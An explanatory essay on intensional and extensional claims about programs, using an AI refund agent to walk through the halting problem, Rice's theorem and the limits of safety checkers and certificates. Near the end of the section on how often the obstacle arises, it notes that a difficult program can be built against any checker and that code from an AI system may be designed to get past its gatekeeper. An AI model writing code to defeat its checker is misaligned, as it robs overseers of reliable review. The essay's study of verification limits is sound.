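# Intensional and extensional claims about programs and AI models, and what safety assurance can certify

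## What a program computes and how it computes it

A claim about a computer program is *extensional* when its truth depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs. It is *intensional* when it concerns how the program reaches those outputs, so it can be true of one program and false of another that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Logicians first drew this distinction for names and mathematical functions. It matters for AI systems because people want assurances of both kinds. A bank may want to know that its payment system never sends more than a certain sum, which is an extensional claim. A regulator may want to know that a lending system does not use the applicant's ethnicity, which is an intensional claim, because two systems can make identical decisions when only one of them uses ethnicity. An *assessor*, the person or body that examines such a system and signs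 a statement about it, has to know which kind of claim they are making, because evidence for one kind can be worthless for the other.

Sorting a list is a simple example. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and moves each back past any larger items before it, much as many people order a hand of cards. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Given the same thousand numbers, both programs return the same ordered list. Lecture notes from the Chennai Mathematical Institute use this example to explain why a function's graph (the set of all its input-output pairs) is too coarse for computing, since all sorting algorithms have the same graph but a programmer wants to tell the efficient ones from the rest.

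On a thousand numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than 9,000. If the numbers are already in order, insertion sort makes only 999 and merge sort about 5,000. Merge sort in its usual form also needs spare memory roughly the size of the list, while insertion sort needs room for only one item. The claim "this program returns its list in ascending order" is true of both programs, and of any other program that computes the same function. The claim "this program never makes more than 10,000 comparisons on a thousand numbers" is true of merge sort but not of insertion sort.

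### Where the words come from

The German logician Gottlob Frege argued in 1892 that a name has both a reference, the thing it designates, and a sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but a person can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic*, other writers made similar distinctions under other names: the Port-Royal Logic used "comprehension" and "denotation", John Stuart Mill used "connotation" and "denotation", and Rudolf Carnap, whose book on the subject appeared in 1947, settled on "intension" and "extension".

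By then the American logician Alonzo Church had already applied Carnap's two terms to functions. Church (1941), in *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion*, set out the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that later became the foundation of functional programming languages, and distinguished two ways to decide whether functions are the same. Functions "in extension" are the same if they accept the same arguments and give the same value for each. We can also treat functions "in intension" and count two as different because their rules differ in meaning, even if the rules always yield the same result. Church admitted that "difference in meaning" is vague and did not try to find the true notion. He wrote that there are many notions of a function in intension, "involving various degrees of intensionality".

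Two programs can count as the same by looser or stricter standards, and Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, arranges some of these on a scale. At the loose end, two programs are the same if no observer could tell them apart by their behaviour. For someone studying efficiency, they must also use comparable resources. At the strict end, only programs with the same text are the same. Kavvos's example is a computer virus that picks its targets by patterns in their code, whatever that code does.

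The logician Yiannis Moschovakis made the link to Frege explicit by identifying the sense of an expression with an algorithm that determines the expression's reference when it is run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two definitions that pick out the even numbers by different procedures. In the first, zero is even, a number is even if the number before it is odd, and a number is odd if the number before it is even. In the second, zero is even, and any other number is even if the number before it is not even.

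"Intensional" is easy to confuse with "intentional". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality, with a *t*, as the power of minds to be about things. An intention in the everyday sense is one particular state of mind. Whether an AI agent meant to overpay a customer is a question about intention, while whether it looked up the order before paying is an intensional question because it concerns how the agent arrived at the payment.

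Philosophers of language count two expressions as having the same intension when they agree in every possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) discusses the functions *x* + 1 and (*x* + 2) − 1. Because arithmetic is the same in every possible world, these functions have the same intension in the philosophers' sense, and the difference between them is "hyperintensional". Logicians and computer scientists say the functions differ in intension because they are different rules for reaching the same value, and claims about programs need this sense of the word.

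### Programs, runs and questions about them

A *program* is a finite text of instructions that a machine can follow, such as the dozen or so lines of insertion sort. It need not give an output for every input. For example, a program might halve any even number but loop forever on an odd one. This program computes a *partial function*, which is a function that may have no value for some inputs. Two programs compute the same partial function when they stop on the same inputs and give the same outputs for them, which is Church's test for sameness in extension.

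Let F(p) be the partial function that program p computes. A property of programs is extensional if, whenever F(p) = F(q), p and q either both have the property or both lack it. Otherwise, it is intensional. *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2022) gives examples of intensional properties that programmers care about: how the running time grows, what relation holds between two variables at a given line, and whether some event happens during execution without affecting the output.

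A *run* is one execution of a program on one input, and its *trace* is the record of the steps or actions in that run. When insertion sort runs on the list 3, 1, 2, the trace records that it compares 3 and 1 and swaps them, compares 3 and 2 and swaps them, then compares 1 and 2 and leaves them in place. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, against which someone can check a claim. A specification for a sorting program might be "on every list of whole numbers, the program stops and returns the same numbers in ascending order." If it required only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

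Questions about programs also differ in how far a mechanical procedure can answer them. A question is *decidable* if some procedure stops with the right answer in every case. "Does this program's text contain the word *postcode*?" is decidable, since a search through the text always ends. A question is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually outputs yes whenever the answer is yes and never outputs yes when the answer is no, though it may run forever when the answer is no. "Does this program stop on this input?" is confirmable, since we can run the program and answer yes if it stops. If it never stops, waiting alone never justifies answering no.

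Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) use the standard formal definitions in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a technical report on filters for language models. A set is decidable if a machine can compute, for any item, whether it belongs to the set. A set is "recursively enumerable" (the textbook term for confirmable) if some machine halts on exactly its members.

Some programs take other programs as input. A *universal system* can run any program if it has unlimited memory and time. The Python interpreter is an example. If it is given an insertion sort program and a list, it sorts the list.

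### An agent that pays refunds

Suppose a shop puts an AI agent in charge of refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, writes a reply and can issue a payment. Before a payment goes out, a few lines of ordinary code compare the amount with a limit. This check is a *gate*, a component that every action must pass through, if no payment can bypass it and it can refuse a payment before it takes effect. Refund limits are a common example in this literature. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a preprint on the governance of autonomous systems, lists "This agent stays within its refund limit" among the properties that no general analysis can settle for arbitrary programs.

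An assessor can make claims about what this agent computes or about how it computes it. Either kind can be an *all-inputs claim*, which is about everything the program would do on every possible input, or a *run-level claim*, which is about one finite execution that has taken place. There are therefore four kinds of claim.

| | Every possible input | One run that has taken place |
|---|---|---|
| **What** (extensional) | "It never pays more than 100 pounds." | "This payment was 80 pounds." |
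| **How** (intensional) | "It never consults the customer's postcode." | "The limit check approved this payment." |

"It never pays more than 100 pounds" is still too loose for a specification, because it is unclear whether two payments of 60 pounds on one request would break it. If it means that no single payment exceeds 100 pounds, then it is true of every agent that makes the same payments for the same requests, or of none of them, however differently they work inside. The claim also covers the unlimited number of requests that nobody has sent yet.

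The claim that an agent never consults the postcode is intensional, because an agent that reads the postcode and ignores it could make the same payments and write the same words as one that never reads it. This claim is easily confused with an extensional one, that changing only the postcode never changes what the agent does. An agent that never consults the postcode satisfies the extensional claim, but so does an agent that reads the postcode and ignores it. Someone worried about unfair treatment may need only the extensional claim, while someone worried about a privacy rule on access to personal data needs the intensional one.

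"This payment was 80 pounds" is about the output for one input, and any program that computes the same function would have paid the same amount. "The limit check approved this payment" is about how the agent produced that output, since another agent could have sent the same 80 pounds without a check. Both claims are about a single finished run, so a complete and accurate trace would settle either of them. No single trace could establish the claims in the left-hand column, though one payment of 150 pounds would refute the claim about the limit.

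### What counts as output

The grid is based on the assumption that the agent's payments count as output. That assumption is a choice of *observation model*, which is a statement of what counts as output, whether text alone, text and actions, or text, actions and timing. The observation model determines where the line between extensional and intensional falls. Kavvos says the choice of model is "entirely up to us".

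Textbook computability theory uses a narrow model that considers only the value a program returns when it ends. For example, one program might loop forever and do nothing, while another loops forever and pays out 150 pounds on every pass. Neither returns a value, so under this model they compute the same partial function, the one with no values. The claim "It never pays more than 100 pounds" is true of the first program but false of the second, so under this model it is intensional. Anyone responsible for the refund budget would want a model that also considers payments.

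Recent work on AI agents therefore widens the model, in more than one way. In *The Two Boundaries*, a company preprint, McCann (2026) treats a program as a function from inputs to pairs, each made up of an output and an "effect-trace", the record of actions such as calls to outside services and writes to a database. Under this definition, any claim about the effect-trace is extensional. But the definition does not cover the endless payer, since a run that never finishes never delivers a finished pair. Amer and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing a finite list of possible actions and judging a program by the sequence it has performed so far. Once a sequence is forbidden, every continuation of it is forbidden as well. The endless payer therefore breaks the limit with its first payment, whether or not it ever stops. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) takes a related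 approach and transfers a theorem about computed functions to observable behaviour, including operations that are not part of the input-output function.

Claims about timing can become extensional in the same way. If the number of steps counts as output, insertion sort and merge sort no longer compute the same function. Baldan and colleagues generalize this idea by treating a property as extensional relative to a chosen notion of program equivalence. In one of their examples, two programs are equivalent if they compute the same function and their resource use grows at the same rate. A claim about that growth rate is then extensional, though it is intensional under the textbook equivalence.

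When an assessor signs the claim that the refund agent "never consults the customer's postcode", what the claim means depends on where the agent gets the postcode. If the agent has to fetch it from the customer database with a tool call, and tool calls count as output, then the claim is about outputs, and a log of the calls is direct evidence for or against it. If customers type their postcode into the request, any use of it happens inside the language model, where no tool call marks it. The claim is then intensional unless the observation model also includes the language model's internal activity.

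If the whole trace of a run were declared to be output, all claims about the run's steps would become extensional, and only claims about the program's text would remain intensional. Widening the observation model in this way would change what the claims are called, but it would not make a claim about all inputs easier to settle. McCann widens the model for nearly the opposite purpose, so that claims about an agent's actions fall under Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding extensional claims about arbitrary programs.

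### What the program is when the system is a language model

The definitions above assume a program that has a text and computes a function, but it is not obvious what the text and the function are for a language model. Developers train the model's *weights*, a very large file of numbers. Code applies the weights to some text to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce a reply, further software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its random choices depend on a number called the *sampling seed*.

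Amer and colleagues fit randomness into the ordinary framework by making the seed an input. They model a language model as a computable function G, where G(u, r) is the output for prompt u when seed r determines the random choices. The same prompt and seed always give the same output, so we can again ask whether two systems compute the same function. A claim that the model never produces a certain output then covers every seed as well as every prompt. If the seed is left out of the input, the system assigns each prompt a probability distribution over replies, and "it refuses such requests at least 99 times in 100" is an extensional claim about that distribution. On real hardware, even a fixed seed may not reproduce a reply exactly, because parallel arithmetic can round differently from one run to the next. Any such factor that can alter the output must also count as part of the input.

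The refund agent's program includes the model, the standing instructions at the start of every prompt, the tools, the code that turns the model's text into a payment order, and the limit check. Its inputs are the customer's messages, the seed, and whatever the order database and other tools send back. If two shops run identical weights but only one has a limit check, "it never pays more than 100 pounds" could be true in that shop and false in the other, so the claim can't be verified from the weights alone. Amer and colleagues assume that G finishes on every prompt and seed, which is reasonable for a single reply of bounded length. An agent that keeps calling tools until it judges the task complete may never finish, so the function it computes can be partial.

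Other claims concern only the program's text or weights, not any run of it. Examples are that the weights file has a certain hash (a short fingerprint that a standard procedure computes from a file's contents) or that the network has 40 layers. These claims are intensional by the test given earlier. Adding a layer that passes its input on unchanged gives a network with 41 layers that computes the same function, and adding a comment to the payment code changes its hash but not its behaviour. Such claims are also among the easiest for an assessor to check. An assessor can count the layers by reading the file, and can check a hash by recomputing it and comparing two short strings, so both questions are decidable. If the hashes of the weights, the code and the standing instructions all match, the assessor can say that the agent in the shop is built from the same files as the one in the laboratory.

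## Which questions about arbitrary programs cannot be decided

No procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops on that input. This is the *halting problem*, which goes back to a paper Alan Turing published in 1937. Nearly every question about what programs compute is at least as hard, and so are most questions about how they compute it.

### The halting problem

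Suppose a procedure D takes the text of a program p and an input w, always stops, and outputs yes if p stops on w and no if it doesn't. We could then write a program G that takes the text of a program and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. G loops forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no.

When G runs on its own text, it loops forever if D outputs yes for this case and stops if D outputs no. D is wrong either way, so no such D can exist.

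The argument shows how to build, for any proposed procedure, a case on which that procedure fails. It does not identify a single program whose halting no procedure can decide. Another procedure may handle that case and fail on a different one.

Although halting is confirmable, never halting is not. If it were, we could alternate steps of the two confirming procedures until one of them output yes, which would decide halting. So a property is not confirmable if a way of confirming it would also let us confirm that programs never halt.

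### Rice's theorem and its proof

If some programs have an extensional property and others do not, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Henry Gordon Rice proved this theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation and published it in 1953.

To prove it, take such a property and let z be a program that loops forever on every input. Suppose z lacks the property. (If z has it, use the opposite property instead, which is decidable exactly when the original one is.) Some other program q has the property. For any program M and any input w, we can write a new program t that does the following with its own input x:

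1. Run M on w and discard the result.
2. Run q on x and return whatever q returns.

If M stops on w, then t always reaches step 2 and computes the same function as q, so t has the property. If M never stops on w, then t never gets past step 1, so it computes the same function as z and lacks the property. A procedure that decided whether t has the property would therefore decide whether M stops on w. Since M and w could be anything, the procedure would solve the halting problem.

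This works without running t. Writing t only requires pasting the texts of M, w and q into a template, which takes no longer if M would run forever.

The proof uses extensionality to conclude that t has the property because q does. The two programs have different texts and take different steps, so this inference holds only because programs that compute the same function cannot differ in an extensional property. Non-triviality, the condition that some programs have the property and others lack it, guarantees that q exists. Without this condition the theorem would be false. For example, every program either stops or doesn't stop on input 7, so a procedure that always outputs yes decides that property.

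The proof also depends on the procedure working on arbitrary programs, because the procedure must handle t for every choice of M and w. The proof therefore leaves open an assessor's questions about one particular program, or about a family of programs too limited to include these constructions.

The same construction works for actions if the observation model counts them as output. Let q be a program that pays 150 pounds on every request, and let t run M on w in a simulation that blocks any payments M makes, then run q. Then t breaks a limit of 100 pounds exactly when M stops on w. So no procedure can decide, for every payment program, whether it keeps to the limit.

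Some questions about programs remain undecidable even when every program under review is certain to stop. Tomás Pérez-Acle gives an example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. For any program M and input w, one can write a program that takes a number n, runs M on w for n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program stops on every input. It always returns 0 exactly when M never stops on w, so no procedure can decide "always returns 0" even for programs that always stop. A language model with a maximum reply length also always stops, but that alone does not make claims about all its replies decidable.

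### What watching a program can confirm

Rice's theorem rules out deciding nontrivial extensional properties of arbitrary programs, but some of these properties can still be confirmed when they hold. For example, we can confirm that a program breaks a payment limit by running it for one step on the first possible request, then two steps on each of the first two requests, three steps on each of the first three, and so on. This procedure eventually reaches every step of every run, so if the program pays 150 pounds on any request, we will find the payment, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo the violation.

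No such procedure exists for compliance. The program t stays within the limit exactly when M never stops on w, so a procedure that confirmed compliance would also confirm that M never stops on w. This argument applies to every procedure, including those that read the code instead of running it.

By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, if an extensional property is confirmable, then a function has it exactly when some finite part of the function has it. A finite part is a table of finitely many of the function's input-output pairs. So a function that has the property must keep it when we add values for inputs on which it had none, and finitely many values must be enough to establish the property.

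The property "returns 5 on input 3" meets both requirements. "Never returns more than 100" fails because the function with no values has this property but loses it if we add the value 150 on some input. "Returns an answer on every input" fails because no finite table covers every input. Its opposite, "gives no answer on some input", fails because the function with no values has this property, but we can extend it to one that answers every input.

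### Prohibition, confidentiality and response

Pérez-Acle applies this reasoning to an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that must approve or reject each one based on its code. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for approving programs and another for rejecting them. Every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a checking procedure can verify in finite time, although the search for one may go on forever. For example, a certificate that a program performs a forbidden action can be the number of steps the program takes to do so. The gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that many steps.

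Requiring certificates is equivalent to requiring confirmability. If every program in a group has a certificate, we can confirm a program's membership by trying all possible certificates in turn. Conversely, if a group is confirmable, the number of steps the confirming procedure takes can serve as the certificate.

Pérez-Acle's first theorem covers a prohibition, a confidentiality rule and a duty to respond. The results below use the refund agent in place of his examples.

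| Rule | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: it never pays more than 100 pounds | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: what it publishes does not depend on a secret | No | No |
| Response: every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |

Under the confidentiality rule, a program receives a secret, 0 or 1, and publishes a sequence of values. It complies if it publishes the same whole sequence for both secrets. An observer sees the values in order but not their timing, and cannot tell whether a run has stopped or is still going.

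Compliance is not confirmable because we can write a program that runs M on w and publishes the secret if M stops. This program complies exactly when M never stops. Leaks are not confirmable either. Suppose a program publishes a 0 at once when the secret is 0, but when the secret is 1, it first runs M on w and publishes a 0 only if M stops. The two published sequences differ exactly when M never stops. Anyone comparing the runs sees a 0 in one and nothing yet in the other, and has no general way to tell a leak from a delay. Some leaks have certificates, such as one run publishing 5 where the other publishes 6, but no procedure confirms every leak.

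For similar reasons, no procedure can confirm every case of a program meeting the duty to respond, or every case of a program violating it. One program takes request number n, runs M on w for n steps, loops forever if M has stopped by then, and otherwise answers. It answers every request if and only if M never stops. Another program runs M on w until it stops before answering anything, so it violates the duty if and only if M never stops.

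Confidentiality and response are also harder to decide than prohibition. A device that could correctly determine whether any program halts could also determine whether a program obeys a prohibition, since we could use it to check whether a search for the forbidden action ever stops. It could not decide the other two rules, which involve an endless series of halting questions. For response, these are whether the first request gets an answer, whether the second does, and so on.

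Pérez-Acle's second theorem is the counterpart of Rice–Shapiro for visible behaviour. It covers categories of programs defined by what an observer sees them do. Such a category is confirmable exactly when a machine can list finite records of events such that the programs in the category are those whose behaviour begins with one of these records. One half of the proof shows why adding behaviour to a program cannot take it out of a confirmable category. Suppose p is in the category and q, which does everything p does and then something extra, is not. For any machine M and input w, we can write a program that copies p's visible behaviour while running M on w unseen, and switches to the rest of q's behaviour if M stops. This program is in the category exactly when M never stops, which no general procedure can confirm, so the category is not confirmable.

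Any rule about visible behaviour that some programs obey and others break must class a program that never does anything visible as either compliant or non-compliant. Whichever class that is, membership in it is not confirmable for programs in general, because a program that has done nothing visible so far may still act.

The wording of a requirement therefore affects whether evidence can confirm it. "On this test request, the agent writes an entry in the audit log before it pays anything" can be confirmed, because once the entry appears, nothing that happens later can undo compliance. "The agent never pays without first writing an entry" can't be confirmed, because an agent that does nothing also complies. "On every request, the agent writes an entry" can't be confirmed either, because it covers infinitely many requests. Pérez-Acle recommends wording requirements, where possible, so that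 a program can show compliance by doing something observable. This often won't be possible, because many requirements for a payment agent concern what it should never do.

### A program whose safety is an open problem

In 1742, Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler with a conjecture whose modern form is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 8 is 3 + 5 and 100 is 3 + 97. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸ but have not proved it.

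Pérez-Acle's example is a program that checks, in turn, whether each even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that isn't, it performs the forbidden action. The program is a few lines long and easy to follow, but it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true.

Pérez-Acle ran a version of the Goldbach program for between ten and a million steps, and the test passed it every time. The longest run covered every even number up to 2,000,004. As a control, he wrote a similar program for the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and the test failed that program at step 1,001. A longer run could show that the Goldbach program is unsafe if Goldbach's conjecture is false, but no run could show that it is safe, even if the conjecture is true. A certificate of its safety would have to prove the conjecture.

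Because this is a single program, Rice's theorem does not show that its safety cannot be proved, and a mathematician may one day settle the question. The example shows that a gatekeeper can have the complete code, understand every line and still be unable to tell whether the program is safe.

### Every sound rulebook misses a safe program of about its own size

A rulebook is *sound* if it never certifies a program that breaks the rule. Since compliance with a prohibition is not confirmable, any sound rulebook must fail to certify some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to write down such a program.

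The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the rulebook would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. To do this, it needs access to its own text, which Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem* makes possible in any general-purpose programming language. If the rulebook certified this program, the search would succeed and the program would perform the forbidden action, so the rulebook would not be sound. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies the program, even though the program is safe, because its search never ends and it never performs the forbidden action.

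This program consists of the rulebook's checking procedure and a wrapper of fixed length. So every sound rulebook of n bits fails to certify some safe program whose length is n bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple safety checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the wrappers were 938 to 949 characters long. None of the checkers certified the program written against it, and none of the programs performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

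Adding the missing program to the rulebook as a special case doesn't make the rulebook complete, because the enlarged rulebook misses another safe program. Every sound rulebook misses infinitely many safe programs. If one missed only finitely many, we could add them all as special cases and get a complete rulebook, which is impossible.

Letting the checker flip coins doesn't make these questions decidable either. Suppose a randomized checker gave the right verdict with probability at least two thirds for every program. We could simulate it on all sequences of coin flips, using longer and longer sequences, until one verdict accounted for more than half of the total probability. That verdict would be correct, so we would have a deterministic procedure for deciding an undecidable question.

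### How often the obstacle arises

These proofs show that hard cases exist but not how common they are. To get some idea, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine with a few registers, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. He then ran a time-limited test, which passes a program if no violation occurs within a set number of steps, and compared its results with the correct answers where he could establish them.

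About 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe. At each program length, half of the unsafe programs committed their first violation within two to six steps. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2 per cent, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent, and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical".

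Running the confidentiality test for longer did not eliminate its errors. From 64 steps up to 4,096, it wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on program length. Each of the 5,434 programs wrongly rejected at 4,096 steps published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other wherever the test stopped. The test never wrongly rejected a compliant program when both runs finished within the time allowed.

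The safety figures are weaker evidence about real software than they may look. Pérez-Acle left out the programs whose correct answer he could not establish, and these are likely to include difficult cases. He also drew instructions at random, which rarely produces a program that waits for something. People often write programs that act at the end of the month or when a customer's tenth order arrives, and these can run for a long time before doing anything notable. He says that the simulations do not estimate the behaviour of deployed agents. They do suggest that safety is usually easy to judge for small programs that nobody designed to be difficult, but the proofs show how to write a difficult program for any given checker. A gatekeeper therefore cannot rely on results from random programs when reviewing code from an AI system that may be trying to get past it.

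### Why intensional claims do not escape

Rice's theorem covers only extensional properties. Questions about how a program works may still be undecidable, though people sometimes infer otherwise from the theorem's scope. The theorem's proof fails for intensional properties because t produces the same outputs as q in a different way, so t may lack an intensional property that q has. A different proof could still show that such a property is undecidable.

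No procedure can decide, for arbitrary programs, the intensional claim that a refund program never consults the customer's postcode. Given any program M and input w, we can write a refund program that receives a request of n characters and runs M on w for n steps. If M has stopped by then, the refund program looks up the postcode and ignores it. It pays 80 pounds in either case. If only payments and replies count as output, the refund program gives the same outputs whether or not M ever stops, so no extensional claim can separate the two cases. But it consults the postcode for some request if and only if M stops on w, so a procedure that decided the intensional claim for arbitrary programs would solve the halting problem.

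Several theorems extend this from single examples to whole classes of claims. In 2008, Andrea Asperti studied properties that two programs must either both have or both lack if they compute the same function and their running times grow at the same rate. Two running times grow at the same rate if, for large inputs, each is at most a constant multiple of the other. Such a property can hold for merge sort but not for insertion sort, because in the worst case merge sort's running time grows like n log n and insertion sort's like n². Asperti showed that any such property is also undecidable, unless it holds for every program or for none.

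The construction in Rice's proof shows why this is plausible. Before starting its main computation, t runs M on w. If M stops, this takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps a billion, regardless of the input to t. A fixed delay does not change how the running time grows, so t ends up in the same group as q, and the argument works as before.

Moyen and Simonsen (2019), in *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem*, weakened the requirement on the property. A set of programs is *partially extensional* if it contains every program that computes some particular function. For other functions, it may include some of the programs and leave out others. They proved that if both a set and its complement are partially extensional, then the set is undecidable. Their theorem also works with finer groupings of programs, so it applies to questions about time and memory.

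Baldan and colleagues give general conditions under which a grouping of programs leads to such a result. Suppose a set contains the whole group of some program a and nothing from the group of another program b. If a procedure could decide membership of the set, we could write a program s that runs the procedure on its own text, then behaves like b if the procedure puts s in the set and like a if it doesn't. The procedure would be wrong about s either way, provided that behaving like a or b puts s in that program's group.

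This proviso holds automatically when groups depend only on the function a program computes. If they also depend on how the program works, the extra steps that s takes could move it to another group. Baldan and colleagues rule this out with two conditions.

The grouping must have a *fair universal program*, an interpreter that can run any program without taking it out of its group. If running time matters, a program's running time must still grow at the same rate when the interpreter runs it. Whether such an interpreter exists can depend on the machine. Baldan and colleagues describe it as a folklore fact that Turing machines with one tape have one, and say that machines with several tapes seem not to.

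The other condition is the *strong smn property*. The ordinary smn theorem is the standard result that we can mechanically write some of a program's inputs into its text. For example, we can turn a program that multiplies two numbers into one that multiplies any number by seven. The strong version also requires that, given two programs, we can build a third that runs one of them on a fixed input and passes the result to the other. This new program must belong to the same group as one given that result directly. When programs are grouped by running time, this means that a fixed amount of work at the start must not change a program's group.

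With both conditions in place, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts correctly in time that grows like n log n. Nor can any procedure decide whether an arbitrary program's running time grows no faster than n log n, or whether it grows at least that fast. Baldan and colleagues replace the fair interpreter with a condition about branching and obtain similar results for relations between variables at a chosen point in a program, such as "this variable is always zero here". These results hold even for a language whose programs can only set a variable to zero, copy one variable to another, add one, test for equality, and choose freely between branches. They cover everyday questions in software engineering, such as whether a certain line can ever run.

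### What a rejection by a sound checker means

Partial extensionality also leads to a result about false alarms. Suppose a checker always stops and approves a program only if the program never returns more than 100. It must reject every program that returns 150 on all inputs, so the set of rejected programs contains every program that computes this constant function. The set is decidable because we can run the checker on any program, so by the theorem of Baldan and colleagues it must contain at least one program from *every* group.

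The checker therefore rejects at least one program for each computable function, including functions whose output never exceeds 100. For example, it rejects some program that returns 0 on every input. Since infinitely many computable functions stay within the limit, the checker raises infinitely many false alarms. A rejection alone doesn't establish anything about what a program computes, but an approval still guarantees that the program's output never exceeds 100.

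The same reasoning applies to intensional claims. Baldan and colleagues consider a checker for programs whose running time grows at least as fast as n³. If it never approves a program wrongly, it must reject some programs whose running time grows exponentially. They show that, for every acceptable behaviour, a checker that always stops must wrongly reject some program with that behaviour. Pérez-Acle's complementary result is that even a checker that may search forever misses a safe program of about its own size. Neither result implies that false alarms are common among the programs people submit, so a sound checker can still be very useful.

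### Intensional claims outside the general theorems

Some intensional claims do not meet the conditions of Baldan and colleagues. One of their examples is the number of different variables a program uses during a run. This number is defined even for a run that never ends, but the strong smn property requires some program to have no value on any input. They also say exact running times, such as "stops after exactly n² + 2 steps", are hard to fit into their framework, because any preliminary work changes the count. They do not claim that these questions are decidable.

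Direct constructions often show that such questions are undecidable anyway. A program can simulate M on w and use a new variable only if M stops, so deciding whether a program ever uses a given variable is as hard as the halting problem. A similar construction works for exact running times, on a machine where a program can keep exact count of its steps. The program spends part of its allotted n² + 2 steps simulating M on w and idles for the rest, but takes one extra step if it finds that M has stopped. It therefore takes exactly n² + 2 steps on every input if and only if M never stops on w.

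Other intensional claims are decidable, such as the earlier example that a program's text contains the word *postcode*. "This program stops within five steps on this input" is also decidable, since we can run the program for five steps and check. In both cases, a limited amount of work, known in advance, shows whether the claim is true. The construction in Rice's proof doesn't work for such claims because it adds M to the program's text and M's steps to its run, which changes what the claims are about.

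A claim can be decidable even if it covers every input. One example is the claim that a program stops within five steps on every input. If the machine reads at most one symbol per step, the program can read at most five input symbols in that time, so we can check the claim by trying the finitely many combinations of those symbols.

A decidable claim about a program's text sometimes implies an undecidable claim about its runs. If the text contains no instruction that could read the postcode, the program does not read it on any input. Pérez-Acle used the same shortcut to label many of his random programs as safe, since a program that lacks the forbidden instruction cannot execute it. The reverse does not hold, because a program may contain the instruction and never reach it. If the language lets programs write and run new code, a check of the text must also rule out the instructions that allow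 this, because the program could otherwise create the missing instruction as it runs.

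## What undecidability means for one particular AI system

Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that works on every program, and an assessor examining one refund agent does not need such a procedure.

Only a question with infinitely many cases can be undecidable, such as "does program p ever pay more than 100 pounds?" asked of every program p. The question "does this agent ever pay more than 100 pounds?" has only one case, so it is decidable. One program always outputs yes, another always outputs no, and one of them is right, even if nobody knows which. The same holds for any finite list of programs. For a thousand agents, some sequence of a thousand answers is correct, and a program can print it.

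Undecidability means that no single method covers all cases. An assessor with one case needs an argument that settles it, and knowing that some program gives the correct answer doesn't supply one. Whether there is such an argument depends on the program being assessed and on what the assessor is willing to assume.

A question can be undecidable even when its infinitely many cases cover only some programs. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, proved a counterpart of Rice's theorem for robots that sense and act in an endless cycle, with a fixed limit on the computation in each cycle. In one of their constructions, a robot stands idle while it simulates another machine, a few steps per cycle, and starts breaking the rule being checked if that machine ever stops. Limiting the computation in each cycle therefore doesn't make a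 robot's long-term behaviour decidable. The theorem matters to a regulator who wants one automatic test for every robot that manufacturers might submit, but an engineer making the case for one particular car doesn't need such a test.

### A safe program that set theory cannot prove safe

Someone may yet prove that the Goldbach program is safe. For some other programs, we know that certain proofs of safety do not exist. Mathematicians can derive nearly all their results from the ZFC axioms of set theory, and a machine can check any such derivation line by line. So we can write a program that goes through all proofs from these axioms in order of length and pays 150 pounds if it finds one that ends in a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. This program stays within a 100-pound limit exactly when ZFC is consistent.

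Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a machine can list its axioms. ZFC meets both conditions, so if the program is safe, ZFC cannot prove that it is. We can prove that ZFC is consistent, and therefore that the program is safe, in a stronger theory that adds the axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists (a kind of infinity so large that ZFC cannot prove there is one). This proof won't reassure anyone who doubts that ZFC is consistent, because the stronger theory is consistent only if ZFC is.

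A claim is unprovable only relative to a particular theory. If a system makes a payment that violates a limit, the violation can be proved in any theory that includes basic arithmetic by checking the record of the run up to that payment.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) gives an example where the limit applies to a verifier. Suppose the verifier, A, always stops and never makes a false claim, though it may return "don't know". A program runs A to check whether the program itself always stops. If A returns "yes", the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. A "yes" would therefore be false, so A never returns it, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to prove that the program stops, but A can never certify it.

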